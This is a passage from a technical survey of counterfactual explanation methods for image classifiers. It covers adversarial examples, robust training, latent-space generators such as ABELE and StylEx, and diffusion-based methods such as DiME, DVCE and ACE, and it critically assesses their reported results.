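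On the other view, the example accurately shows something the network is sensitive to. Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues, who showed that adversarial examples can arise from features in the training data that predict the class well but that small changes can disrupt. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that one can even train a classifier on adversarial examples alone, which would be impossible if the alterations were meaningless noise. For the networks that learned to recognise JPEG compression, for example, a faithful counterfactual might well be a photograph with traces of compression too faint for people to notice.

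The second view seems right about faithfulness, and the first about usefulness. An imperceptible change that alters the decision proves that the classifier does not rely only on what people can see. But the user cannot learn from it which visible features mattered, or whether the same change would affect other photographs.

Testing a change on a retrained copy of the network can help show whether it exploits a quirk of the original. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) counts how many counterfactuals also change the decision of a retrained model, and calls the result the non-adversarial rate. The name is too strong, because Goodfellow and colleagues note that adversarial examples are often misclassified by several networks, including ones with different designs or different training data. A high rate is evidence that the changes use something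 the networks have in common, but people may still find those changes meaningless.

### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Most later methods deal with the problem by restricting the search to images that a generator can produce. Another remedy is to change the classifier. Adversarial training chooses the weights *θ* that minimise the average of

max over small *δ*: *L(x + δ, y, θ)*

where *L* is the error on a training image *x* with the label *y*. For each image, the algorithm first finds the small alteration that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If this works, imperceptible changes no longer cross the decision boundary, so the search for a counterfactual has to make larger ones. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) also runs the counterfactual search during training and uses altered inputs from along the way as adversarial examples.

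*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a simple model of why the larger changes would look meaningful. The data has two classes, +1 and −1. One feature matches the class 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Any single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

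An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reduces this accuracy to 0.1%. Each shift is too small to notice against the ordinary variation of 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 95% of the time, but the same shifts don't affect it. Adversarial training favours this classifier. Its decision changes only when the strong feature changes, and a person could see that change.

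Augustin and colleagues use adversarially trained classifiers to make counterfactuals for photographs. They allow a fixed amount of change and search within that limit for the image that the classifier assigns to the target class with the greatest confidence, rather than for the smallest change that alters the decision. Features of the target class then appear in the picture. Part of the change may be unnecessary, because it only increases the classifier's confidence in a decision that has already switched.

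Their own training procedure, RATIO, also trains the network to have low confidence in unrelated images, even after the most damaging small alteration. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly before and after such alterations.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 / 0.0 | 90.8 / 70.4 | 93.5 / 70.5 |
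| House numbers | 97.3 / 0.9 | 94.4 / 68.1 | 96.8 / 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 43.2 | 74.4 / 42.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 47.7 | 95.5 / 43.0 |

The RATIO networks in the table were trained against alterations half as large as those used in adversarial training, which accounts for much of RATIO's higher accuracy on unaltered images. With the smaller alterations, ordinary adversarial training reached 94.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 65.0% after the attack. Compared with those results, RATIO was more robust but half a point less accurate on unaltered images.

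The choice of distance still matters with a robust classifier. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) compared three distances on ImageNet photographs. The L1 distance changed single pixels to extreme colours, while the straight-line distance (L2) altered the background as well as the object. The third, L1.5, is an intermediate distance they proposed, which raises each change to the power 1.5 before adding them up. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for 94 images and found only 38% of the L1.5 images realistic, compared with 34% for L2 and 24% for L1. They saw meaningful features of the target class in nearly two-thirds of the images for both L1.5 and L2.

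A more basic limitation is that the edits explain only the robust classifier's decisions. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the ordinary classifier relies on the 10,000 weak features and the robust one on the single strong feature. A counterfactual from the robust classifier would therefore change a feature that the ordinary classifier does not use, and would not explain the ordinary classifier's decision. The features that real networks learn probably overlap more than this, but Tsipras and colleagues argue that ordinary and robust networks still learn fundamentally different ones. If a hospital replaces its ordinary classifier with a robust one, the edits explain the new classifier's decisions, but more of those decisions may be wrong.

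Edits from a robust classifier can still suggest what to test in an ordinary one. When Boreiko and colleagues changed images of other objects, such as a bell pepper, into Granny Smith apples, text-like shapes kept appearing. They looked through the 1,300 training images of Granny Smiths and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. The robust network had apparently learned the watermark as a shortcut. The researchers then added the iStockphoto watermark to test images and ran three networks on them. The table shows each network's precision, the percentage of images it labelled "Granny Smith" that belonged to that class.

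| Network | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3 | 53.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3 | 68.3 |

The watermark test, rather than the robust network's edits, showed that the ordinary networks had the same weakness and that it was more severe in the ordinary ResNet-50. Boreiko and colleagues found a similar shortcut for white sharks. When they edited an image of a coral reef towards the class "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but when they edited it towards "white shark", a grid appeared. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. They did not report testing the cages on ordinary networks, so this shortcut is well supported only for the robust one.

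### Borrowing pixel values from other images

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, leave the classifier unchanged and use no generator. They limit the search by taking new pixel values from images that the classifier already considers diseased. To turn a "healthy" scan into a "diseased" one, their method follows these steps:

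1. In advance, a tool called ReX explains each diseased image in a reference set. It covers different parts of the image, usually with black, and records which uncovered parts are enough to keep the diagnosis. It repeats this with smaller parts until it can pick out a small set of sufficient pixels.
2. For a query classified as healthy, the algorithm finds the nearest diseased image by straight-line distance.
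3. It lists the pixel values in that image's explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them by size.
4. It places a small rectangle on the query, at the position of the explanation's centre in the diseased image. A clinician can choose a different position.
5. It shifts the pixels inside the rectangle towards the nearest values on the list. If the classifier still answers "healthy", it shifts them further, and if the image gets too far from the query, it tries a larger rectangle.
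6. Once the decision changes, it smooths the outline of the altered area and returns the image.

The set of sufficient pixels is much like a pertinent positive. A second version of the method uses what Kelly and colleagues call complete explanations. The pixels in a complete explanation are sufficient, and covering them also changes the diagnosis. This version did better in the experiments.

The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. Each brain scan is a single slice, and the full dataset has 20 to 88 slices per patient, so the scans come from far fewer than 560 people. An edit counted as a success if it changed the decision and stayed within a set distance of the original. The version with complete explanations succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure designed to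 match human judgements of similarity. For skin lesions, it succeeded 67% of the time at the looser limit of 0.48. Success rates were the same at limits of 0.2 and 0.21 on a measure of structural difference.

At small distances, the method beat a GAN, a diffusion model and a simple alternative that pasted the whole explanation from the nearest diseased image into the query. On skin lesions, these three succeeded more often when the limit allowed large changes. In the examples shown, pasting replaced the entire lesion.

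These results show that the edits are valid and fairly close to the original, but so are adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial attack, which Kelly and colleagues did not include in their comparisons, would probably have changed nearly every decision with far smaller alterations. A comparison based on closeness therefore cannot show that an edit is a good explanation.

Their edits should be less arbitrary, because the algorithm tries only a few rectangles and a short list of values and so cannot tune thousands of pixels individually, as an adversarial attack does. The changes are also local and large enough to see. But the single-pixel attacks show that a visible, local change can still be meaningless, and the edits are less closely tied to the classifier's reasons than the term "causal explanation" suggests. ReX finds pixels that are sufficient in a particular arrangement, in a different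 image, with everything else covered. The algorithm then discards the arrangement and keeps only a sorted list of brightness values, so a rectangle can match a tumour's brightness without having its shape or texture.

The algorithm stops as soon as the decision changes, so the edited image may also lie only just across the decision boundary. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals* requires a faithful counterfactual to keep its new class under small further changes, and an image this close to the boundary might not. Even the final smoothing could reverse the decision, because the published algorithm does not run the classifier again afterwards. However, the evaluation counts only images that did change class.

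Kelly and colleagues want to audit the classifier, so they do not regard an unrealistic edit as a failure. If a small patch with no medical meaning changes the decision from "healthy" to "diseased", they consider that a flaw worth exposing. They take adversarial examples to reveal a real sensitivity in the classifier, which is reasonable for an auditor. But a clinician would be misled if they mistook the patch for the sign of disease that the classifier relies on.

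To test whether the borrowed values matter, one could shift the pixels in the same rectangle of the image by the same amount, but towards values taken from healthy images. If the decision changed just as often, the classifier would be reacting to any disturbance of that size, and the explanations from ReX would have contributed nothing. One could also repeat the edit at the same place in other patients' scans to test whether it works more generally. Kelly and colleagues report neither test, and they leave whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

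## Generating examples from a learned latent space

Kelly and colleagues limited their search by using pixel values from real scans. Other methods limit the search to a generator's latent space, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. A generator trained on images of digits or skin lesions cannot easily produce the fine-grained noise of an adversarial example.

### Searching for a latent vector

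Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, give the usual objective. If *g* turns latent vectors into images and *z* is the query's latent vector, the search looks for the *z′* that minimises

*L*(*f*(*g*(*z′*)), *y′*) + *λd*(*g*(*z*), *g*(*z′*))

The first term is low when the classifier assigns the decoded image to the target class *y′*, and the second is low when that image resembles the decoded query. Wachter and colleagues' objective has the same two parts, but their algorithm adjusts the input itself, while this one adjusts *z′*. It computes how each pixel should change to alter the decision, then how *z′* should change to change the pixels that way.

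With an autoencoder, the encoder computes *z*. Another common generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A standard GAN has no encoder, so one has to search for the latent vector whose image best matches the query.

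For example, suppose an image has two pixels, which are equally bright in every realistic image. The generator *g*(*z*) = (*z*, *z*) can then produce all the realistic images and no others. A classifier multiplies the first pixel by 3, subtracts the second, and labels the image "malignant" if the result is at least 4. The query (1, 1) scores 2. A direct search over pixel values finds (1.6, 0.8), the nearest point that scores 4, but this image is unrealistic because its pixels differ. A search over *z* finds (2, 2), which is realistic but more than twice as far from the query.

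The restriction also hides the fact that brightening the second pixel lowers the score. The generator cannot brighten one pixel without the other, so the counterfactual suggests that the classifier responds to brightness in general. Kelly and colleagues avoid generators partly for this reason, arguing that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary or the generator's learned representation of a normal image.

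Dhurandhar and colleagues also used an autoencoder to keep images realistic, but only as a penalty, so their search could still leave the data manifold if that improved the rest of the objective enough to outweigh the penalty. A latent search can leave it only where the generator produces unrealistic images.

### ExplainGAN and CDeepEx

*ExplainGAN*, an early design by Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, explains two-class classifiers with a generator trained on their decisions. It sorts the training images by the class the classifier predicts, right or wrong, and trains an encoder for each group. A decoder uses a query image's latent vector to produce a reconstruction, a version of the image in the opposite class, and a mask that marks which pixels should change. The final image takes the marked pixels from the new version and the rest from the query.

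The training loss rewards realistic images, accurate reconstructions and new versions that the classifier puts in the opposite class. It also favours small, connected masks, because a viewer cannot tell which change mattered if every pixel changes slightly. Once trained, the network produces a counterfactual in a single pass, without a search.

Samangouei and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that tells two ultrasound views of the heart apart. The edits suggested that the classifier relied on the right ventricle and the shape of the sac around the heart, but not on the right atrium. To test the edited scans, they trained new classifiers on them alone. On real test scans, a classifier trained on the final, blended images was 91.4% accurate, one trained on the decoder's unblended new versions was 97.3% accurate, and one trained on real scans was 99.7% accurate. The edited scans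 therefore contain features that distinguish the two views, but the original classifier may not use them. The discriminators reward anything typical of the target class, so the generator may also change details that the classifier ignores.

Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, train the generator without reference to the classifier, so the same generator can help to explain several classifiers. They look for the latent vector closest to the query's that meets two conditions:

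- The classifier considers the original class and the chosen alternative equally likely.
- It considers every other class less likely than these two.

The resulting image lies on the decision boundary, and its difference from the query is the explanation. The second condition is needed because a 4 and a 9 can be equally likely in an image that the classifier labels as an 8. When Feghahati and colleagues left it out, a third class was usually more likely than either of the two being compared. They also add the original reconstruction error back to each generated image so that the search starts exactly at the query.

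To check that the explanations depended on the classifier, the researchers trained digit classifiers that had seen few or no 8s, with accuracies on 8s of 0%, 30%, 60% and 99%. They then used the same generator to explain why each classifier did not label a digit as an 8. The suggested changes looked more like an 8 as accuracy on 8s rose. Since only the classifier had changed, the generator alone cannot have determined the explanations.

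In another test, Feghahati and colleagues added a grey square to the corner of every 8 in the training data. The classifier then recognised only 5% of ordinary 8s, and labelled 77% of other digits as 8s if they had the square. The explanation for "why not 8?" was the missing square. A generator trained only on ordinary digits probably could not have drawn the square, and they do not say which digits they trained theirs on.

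Their most striking example is less conclusive. They trained a network to distinguish blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. The explanations pointed to the eyes, and they concluded that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. When they lightened the eyes in a picture of a dark-haired woman, the probability of "blonde" rose, but their graphs show that the probability of the original class stayed above 90%, so eye colour seems to have influenced the network's output without determining the predicted class.

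### How ABELE produces both kinds of example

CDeepEx returns one image on the boundary, whereas ABELE maps the region around the query and generates several examples on each side. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced ABELE in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. It needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works for classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. Metta and colleagues used it for the skin lesions described earlier.

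ABELE's generator is an adversarial autoencoder, which adds a discriminator to the usual encoder and decoder. The discriminator receives latent vectors instead of images. It learns to tell encoded images from vectors drawn at random from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The encoded images then fill the distribution without large gaps, so new vectors drawn from it should also decode to plausible images.

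To explain a decision, ABELE encodes the query and uses a genetic search to create neighbours of its latent vector. The search keeps the best of a set of candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this over many generations. ABELE takes its scoring rule from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). When the search is looking for neighbours in the query's class, a candidate at distance *d* from the query gets 1 − *d* points, plus 1 if it has the right class and minus 1 if it is identical to the query. A neighbour of the same class at a distance of 0.2 scores 1.8, an exact copy of the query scores 1, and a closer neighbour of another class, at 0.1, scores 0.9. A second version of the search rewards neighbours of other classes, so ABELE gets cases from both sides of the decision boundary, which random sampling around the query might not provide.

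The discriminator then rates how well each neighbour fits the distribution of encoded images, and those rated below 0.5 are discarded. ABELE decodes the rest and runs the classifier on the resulting images. This produces a table with one row per remaining neighbour, containing its latent numbers and the class the classifier assigned to its decoded image.

ABELE fits a decision tree to this table. Suppose there are two latent numbers, the query is at (0.2, 0.4), and the classifier calls it a 9. The tree might have these rules:

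| First number | Second number | Class | Conditions the query breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.5 | at most 1 | 9 | 0 |
| at most 0.5 | above 1 | 4 | 1 |
| above 0.5 | at most 0.3 | 7 | 2 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.3 | 9 | 1 |

The query's own rule is the one whose conditions it meets. ABELE then looks at the rules for other classes and chooses the one with the fewest conditions that the query breaks as the opposing rule. Here that is the rule for 4. ABELE counts broken conditions and ignores distance, so it chooses 4 even though the query would have to move by 0.6 to become a 4 and only about 0.32 to become a 7.

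This method of choosing may explain why, in Metta and colleagues' example of the benign mole, the opposing rule led to basal cell carcinoma and not to the more common benign keratosis. They report that a single threshold separated the mole from the carcinoma, with a mole requiring the seventh of the 256 latent numbers to be above −1.01. No opposing rule can break fewer than one condition, however many neighbours belong to another class.

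A doctor can't interpret a rule about the seventh latent number, so ABELE turns its rules into images. It draws random latent vectors, keeps those that satisfy the query's rule and pass the discriminator's check, and decodes them into similar examples, which Guidotti and colleagues call exemplars. It decodes vectors that satisfy the opposing rule into counterfactuals, called counter-exemplars. ABELE also makes a heat map from the median difference between the query and its exemplars at each pixel, which shows where the image could vary without changing class.

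For a handwritten 9, the exemplars included digits that looked a lot like a 4 but whose loop was still closed at the top. A gap in the loop turned the digit into a 4, and too thin a lower part turned it into a 7. The two kinds of example work well together here because the exemplars show how far the shape can vary without changing the decision, and the counter-exemplars show what does change it.

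Guidotti and colleagues do not describe running the classifier on the finished examples. These examples satisfy the tree's rule, but the tree only approximates the classifier, so some may not be valid. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface, tested with doctors and laypeople, that avoids this problem for its counter-exemplar. It chooses the counter-exemplar from neighbours that the classifier has already labelled.

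### Testing ABELE

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they used it to explain the decisions of a random forest and a neural network. They trained the autoencoders on 80% of each test set, or 8,000 images. Reconstruction error is the typical difference between an original pixel and its reconstruction, calculated as a root mean square.

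| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest accuracy (%) | 96.9 | 86.5 | 46.1 |
| Neural network accuracy (%) | 99.2 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| Latent numbers per image | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reconstruction error, training images | 39.80 | 27.41 | 20.26 |
| Reconstruction error, test images | 43.64 | 30.15 | 45.12 |

The main test compared ABELE's tree with LIME, a popular method that hides segments of an image, records how the classifier's predictions change, and fits a linear model to the results. Guidotti and colleagues measured how often each simple model made the same prediction as the classifier on images generated around the query. ABELE's tree agreed with the random forests more often than LIME's linear model did on all three datasets. For the neural networks, LIME's average agreement was slightly higher, but ABELE's varied much less from image to image.

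This comparison has two weaknesses. ABELE and LIME generate different images around the query, so one method may have had an easier set to match. Guidotti and colleagues also define the measure using the same neighbourhood that was used to fit the simple model. A decision tree can memorise those neighbours, so new ones would have been a better test.

One test used ABELE's examples as the stored cases of a nearest-neighbour classifier. With one to four examples, they did better than real images chosen by MMD-critic, but with more, MMD-critic's images did better. This test rewards examples typical of their true class. It does not measure whether they explain the original classifier's decision, which may depend on something untypical.

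ABELE's heat maps were also much more stable than LIME's when noise was added to the query. On a measure of how sharply the map changes with the input (lower is better), ABELE scored 0.38 and LIME 1.49 for the neural network on MNIST. Guidotti and colleagues credit the autoencoder, which tends to remove noise. Some of the stability may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the classifier.

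### Why poor reconstructions undermine the labels

On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error was 20.26 for training images and 45.12 for test images. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the test error is about 18% of the range. The error for MNIST is almost as large, but it is similar for training and test images. The CIFAR-10 error more than doubles from training to test images, which suggests that the autoencoder had partly memorised its 8,000 training photographs. The autoencoder also had to compress each image's 3,072 colour values into only 16 numbers.

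The classifier labels the picture that the decoder makes from a latent vector, not the vector itself. If the decoder turns a photograph of a cat into a brown blur, the classifier's label for the blur may have little to do with how it recognised the cat. It might have used the texture of the fur, which is missing from every neighbour. The tree then learns how the classifier labels blurred images, and the exemplars illustrate those rules.

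The fidelity test would not reveal the problem, because it compares the tree's answers with the classifier's answers for the same decoded pictures. A tree could match the classifier perfectly on blurred pictures without explaining its decision about the original photograph. A simple check would be to reconstruct the query and run the classifier on the result. If the class changes, the neighbours relate to a different decision from the one that needs explaining. An unchanged class is less conclusive, since the classifier could reach the same answer from other features. Guidotti and colleagues do not report this check, and they leave out examples for CIFAR-10 for lack of space.

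Medical images pose a similar difficulty. Metta and colleagues first trained a standard adversarial autoencoder on skin lesions, but it produced only a few kinds of image, a problem known as mode collapse. They had more success by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and adding layers until the network could handle 224 by 224. Even then, the reconstruction error, measured on a different scale from the figures above, ranged from 0.08 for the most common type of lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. The examples are therefore likely to be least reliable for rare diagnoses.

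### StylEx

A generator trained only to draw realistic images can miss a small detail that the classifier depends on. *Explaining in Style* (Lang and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, a method that includes the classifier in the generator's training. StylEx is also meant to change one visible attribute at a time, whereas the pigment and the brown spots changed together in DeGrave and colleagues' altered skin lesion.

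StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts a latent vector into thousands of numbers called style coordinates, which control the layers of the generator. Earlier research found that changing one coordinate often changes a single attribute, such as the size of the pupils. The coordinates of a standard StyleGAN2 describe what varies in the images, whether or not the classifier responds to it.

During training, an encoder turns each image *x* into a latent vector, and StylEx adds the classifier's output *C(x)* to that vector before generating a reconstruction *x′*. The loss includes the usual GAN terms, the difference between *x* and *x′*, and a classifier term:

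*D*(*C(x′)* ‖ *C(x)*)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the classifier gives the original a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, a reconstruction with 85% and 15% has a divergence of only 0.01, while one with 50% each has a divergence of 0.51. The generator therefore has to preserve whatever the classifier used to tell cats from dogs, even if it covers only a few pixels.

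After training, an algorithm called AttFind looks for the coordinates that influence the decision. To find those that make images look more like dogs to the classifier, it takes these steps:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not label as dogs.
2. Change each coordinate in both directions in every image, and measure the average rise in the score for "dog".
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
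4. Remove the images whose score this change raised by more than a set amount, and repeat the search on the rest.

Removing images in the last step helps AttFind find different attributes, because the next coordinate has to work on images where the previous one did not. AttFind also discards a coordinate if increasing and decreasing it both raise the average score, since such a coordinate has no consistent meaning.

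For a single query, StylEx can show the coordinates with the largest individual effects. If no single coordinate changes the decision, it can change several together, adding the most effective remaining coordinate each time until the class changes. The classification of one leaf photograph went from "sick" to "healthy" only after three changes, each of which had a small effect alone.

Lang and colleagues tested 1,000 images for each classifier and measured the percentage for which changing up to ten coordinates altered the decision. The table gives these percentages for StylEx, for AttFind applied to a standard StyleGAN2, and for a method that selects a standard GAN's coordinates by how much they differ between the classes.

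| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, standard GAN | Coordinates that differ between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Cat or dog | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |

For faces, almost all the improvement came from searching for coordinates that affect the classifier, and a standard GAN was good enough. For leaves and retinas, training the GAN with the classifier mattered a great deal. The standard GAN generated only healthy retinas, so no change to its coordinates could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely changed the decision, but changing 40 did so for 94% of images.

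These percentages are flip rates, so they measure validity. A high flip rate could come from changes that nobody can see, especially since the training rewards the generator for reproducing the classifier's output. A user study makes this unlikely for most attributes. Participants who saw two animations of one attribute recognised a third example of it in 92% to 98% of trials, depending on the classifier. When asked to describe the most influential coordinate for perceived age, every participant mentioned glasses.

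StylEx gives better evidence than a single edited image that an attribute generally affects a classifier's output, because AttFind selects attributes by their average effect over many images. The classifier for perceived age evidently associates glasses with age in general. But averages can hide an attribute that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others, and a coordinate may also change attributes that people don't notice. If adding glasses also added faint wrinkles, the measured effect would be due to both.

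### What newer methods have kept

Recent methods still combine a generator with the classifier's outputs, but the two now interact differently. Cao and colleagues divide earlier work into methods that search a fixed generator and methods that train the generator on the classifier's outputs. A fixed generator can be reused, but the search can stall because the signal from the classifier weakens as it passes back through two networks. Training the generator avoids this problem but usually requires a new generator for each classifier.

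LeapFactual keeps an existing generator and trains a smaller model, conditioned on the classifier's predictions, to move vectors around the generator's latent space. On handwritten digits, it reached the target class 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a generator trained on the classifier's outputs and 82.8% for a plain latent search. Like ABELE, it needs only the classifier's predictions, so it could explain a person's judgements. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify faces as smiling or not.

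Plain latent search did far worse in another comparison. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested REVISE, which searches the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. Only 2% of its counterfactuals for digits and 19% of those for clothing reached the target class. The gap between these results and Cao and colleagues' 82.8% suggests that success depends heavily on the classifier, the generator and the settings.

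Chowdhury and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that a separate encoder does not represent images the way the classifier does. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own last hidden layer as the latent space and trains a decoder to turn its vectors into images. It moves the query's vector in a straight line across the boundary between two classes to its mirror image on the other side. In the example used for nearest neighbours, the query's hidden vector was (4, 1), and the classifier labelled an image "malignant" if the first number was above 3. The path therefore runs from (4, 1) through (3, 1) on the boundary to (2, 1). An image decoded from (3.5, 1) should still be classified as malignant, and one from (2.5, 1) as benign.

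Mirror-CFE produces both similar and dissimilar examples, as ABELE does, and its decoder's loss includes a Kullback–Leibler term like the one in StylEx. But a classifier discards details it does not need, so the decoder produced blurry or artificial-looking pictures for larger images. Chowdhury and colleagues solved this by also giving the decoder information from the classifier's earlier layers, so the last hidden layer alone no longer determines the picture.

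Using the classifier's own latent space does not prevent adversarial examples either. In the examples Chowdhury and colleagues show, most of the clothing images and the blood cell image had changed class just past the boundary without a meaningful visible change. Visible features of the target class appeared only further along the path. Their automatic check for adversarial examples blurs each image and classifies it again. In both datasets, 99% of the images just past the boundary kept their new class after blurring, so passing this check is poor evidence that a change is meaningful.

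*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) again uses a separate autoencoder and leaves both it and the classifier unchanged. At each step, the method decodes the latent vector, runs the classifier on the image and passes the gradient back through the decoder, much as in the original objective. A flow model, which is closely related to a diffusion model, helps keep the result realistic.

They also address the reconstruction errors that weakened ABELE. Their method pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the region it is allowed to edit, as ExplainGAN's mask did. When it edited photographs of faces to add or remove a smile, 99.6% of the results changed class. The edited images were also closer to real photographs than those of two other recent latent-space methods, scoring 2.18 against 7.56 and 13.6 on a standard statistical measure where lower is better. Pasting probably accounts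 for some of this improvement, since most of each image comes from a real photograph.

Zeng and colleagues choose the editable region from a heat map of the classifier's response to the target class, keeping the top 5% of pixels for smiles and adding a small margin. Pasting the original pixels back everywhere else avoids reconstruction errors there. But if the classifier also relied on something outside the editable region, such as the background, the counterfactual cannot show it.

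## Generating counterfactuals with diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model builds an image in many small steps, and a classifier can influence each of them, whereas an autoencoder or a GAN turns a latent vector into an image in a single pass. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as the dominant approach to visual counterfactuals because it produces realistic images and allows control.

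### Diffusion and classifier guidance

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. At noise level *t*, a clean image *x* becomes

*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x* + √(1 − *aₜ*) · *ε*

where *ε* is random noise and *aₜ* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* rises. If *aₜ* is 0.64, a pixel with the value 0.5 and a noise value of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. A network learns to predict *ε* from *xₜ*. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this until the image is clean. To edit a photograph, it adds enough noise to erase the details but not the layout, and then removes the noise again.

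Left alone, the model would turn the noisy photograph into some similar photograph. Classifier guidance steers it towards a target class *y* by changing the predicted noise. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the formula as

*ε̂* = *e*(*xₜ*) − √(1 − *aₜ*) · ∇log *p*(*y* | *xₜ*)

Here *e*(*xₜ*) is the diffusion model's prediction, and the gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise the classifier's confidence in *y*. Suppose the model predicts a noise value of 0.9 for the pixel above, and the gradient there is 0.5. The guided prediction is then 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Solving the first formula for *x* gives a clean pixel of 0.575 when the noise value is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.6, so the guidance brightens the pixel, in line with the positive gradient.

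The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Up to a constant, the log-probability of an image given a class is the log-probability of the image plus the log-probability of the class given the image. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of the first term and the classifier supplies the gradient of the second, so the guided steps lead to images that are realistic and typical of the class.

Computing *p*(*y* | *xₜ*) requires classifying a noisy image, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images. Its gradient on a noisy image may therefore have little to do with how it classifies clean ones. One could train a second classifier on noisy images, but the edits would then follow that classifier's gradients instead of those of the classifier being explained.

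### DiME, DVCE and ACE

DiME, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the classifier only on clean images. At every step it denoises a copy of the current image completely, runs the classifier on the result, and uses the gradient to steer the noisy version. For a face that the classifier labels "not smiling", the method works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of a 200-step scale.
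2. It runs the classifier on a clean image, which at first is the original photograph, and computes a loss with three parts. One is low when the classifier answers "smiling". The other two are low when the image resembles the original, in its pixels and in the features that a vision network extracts from it.
3. It computes how each pixel should change to lower the loss, and divides by √*aₜ* to convert this into a change to the noisy image.
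4. The diffusion model predicts the slightly less noisy image at step 59, and DiME shifts the prediction in the direction from step 3.
5. The diffusion model denoises a copy of this image all the way to step 0, without guidance. This copy is the next clean image for the classifier.
6. DiME repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left. If the classifier still answers "not smiling", it starts again with a larger weight on the classifier's part of the loss.

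DiME is slow because of the complete denoising in step 5, which takes 59 small denoising steps the first time, 58 the next, and so on. Oueslati and colleagues put the total at about 1,800 per counterfactual.

DVCE, by Augustin, Boreiko and others, follows a single path from the noisy photograph to the finished image. It gets more meaningful gradients from an adversarially trained, or robust, classifier. As Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) explain in *CounterFlow*, if the robust classifier's gradient points in a sufficiently different direction from that of the classifier being explained, DVCE projects it onto a cone around the explained classifier's gradient. With a 30-degree cone, for example, a robust gradient 50 degrees away would move to 30 degrees away. A small step in the resulting direction still raises the explained classifier's score, but the robust classifier influences which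 visible features appear.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, describe the projection the other way round, with the robust gradient at the centre. They object that the robust classifier can obscure the explained classifier's contribution. This objection is serious even under Sevellec and colleagues' description, because many different edits would raise the explained classifier's score, and DVCE favours those that would also raise the robust classifier's score.

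ACE, a later method by Jeanneret and colleagues, starts with an adversarial attack that alters the image to change the classifier's decision. At each step, it passes the image through the diffusion model's denoising process, which removes meaningless noise and leaves only changes that look like parts of a face. ACE then marks the regions that differ most from the original photograph and uses the diffusion model to redraw only those regions while restoring the rest. Luu and colleagues point out that the largest differences are not always the relevant ones. The diffusion model may have changed the style of the background on its own, and ACE could keep that change and discard a smaller one that affected the classifier's decision.

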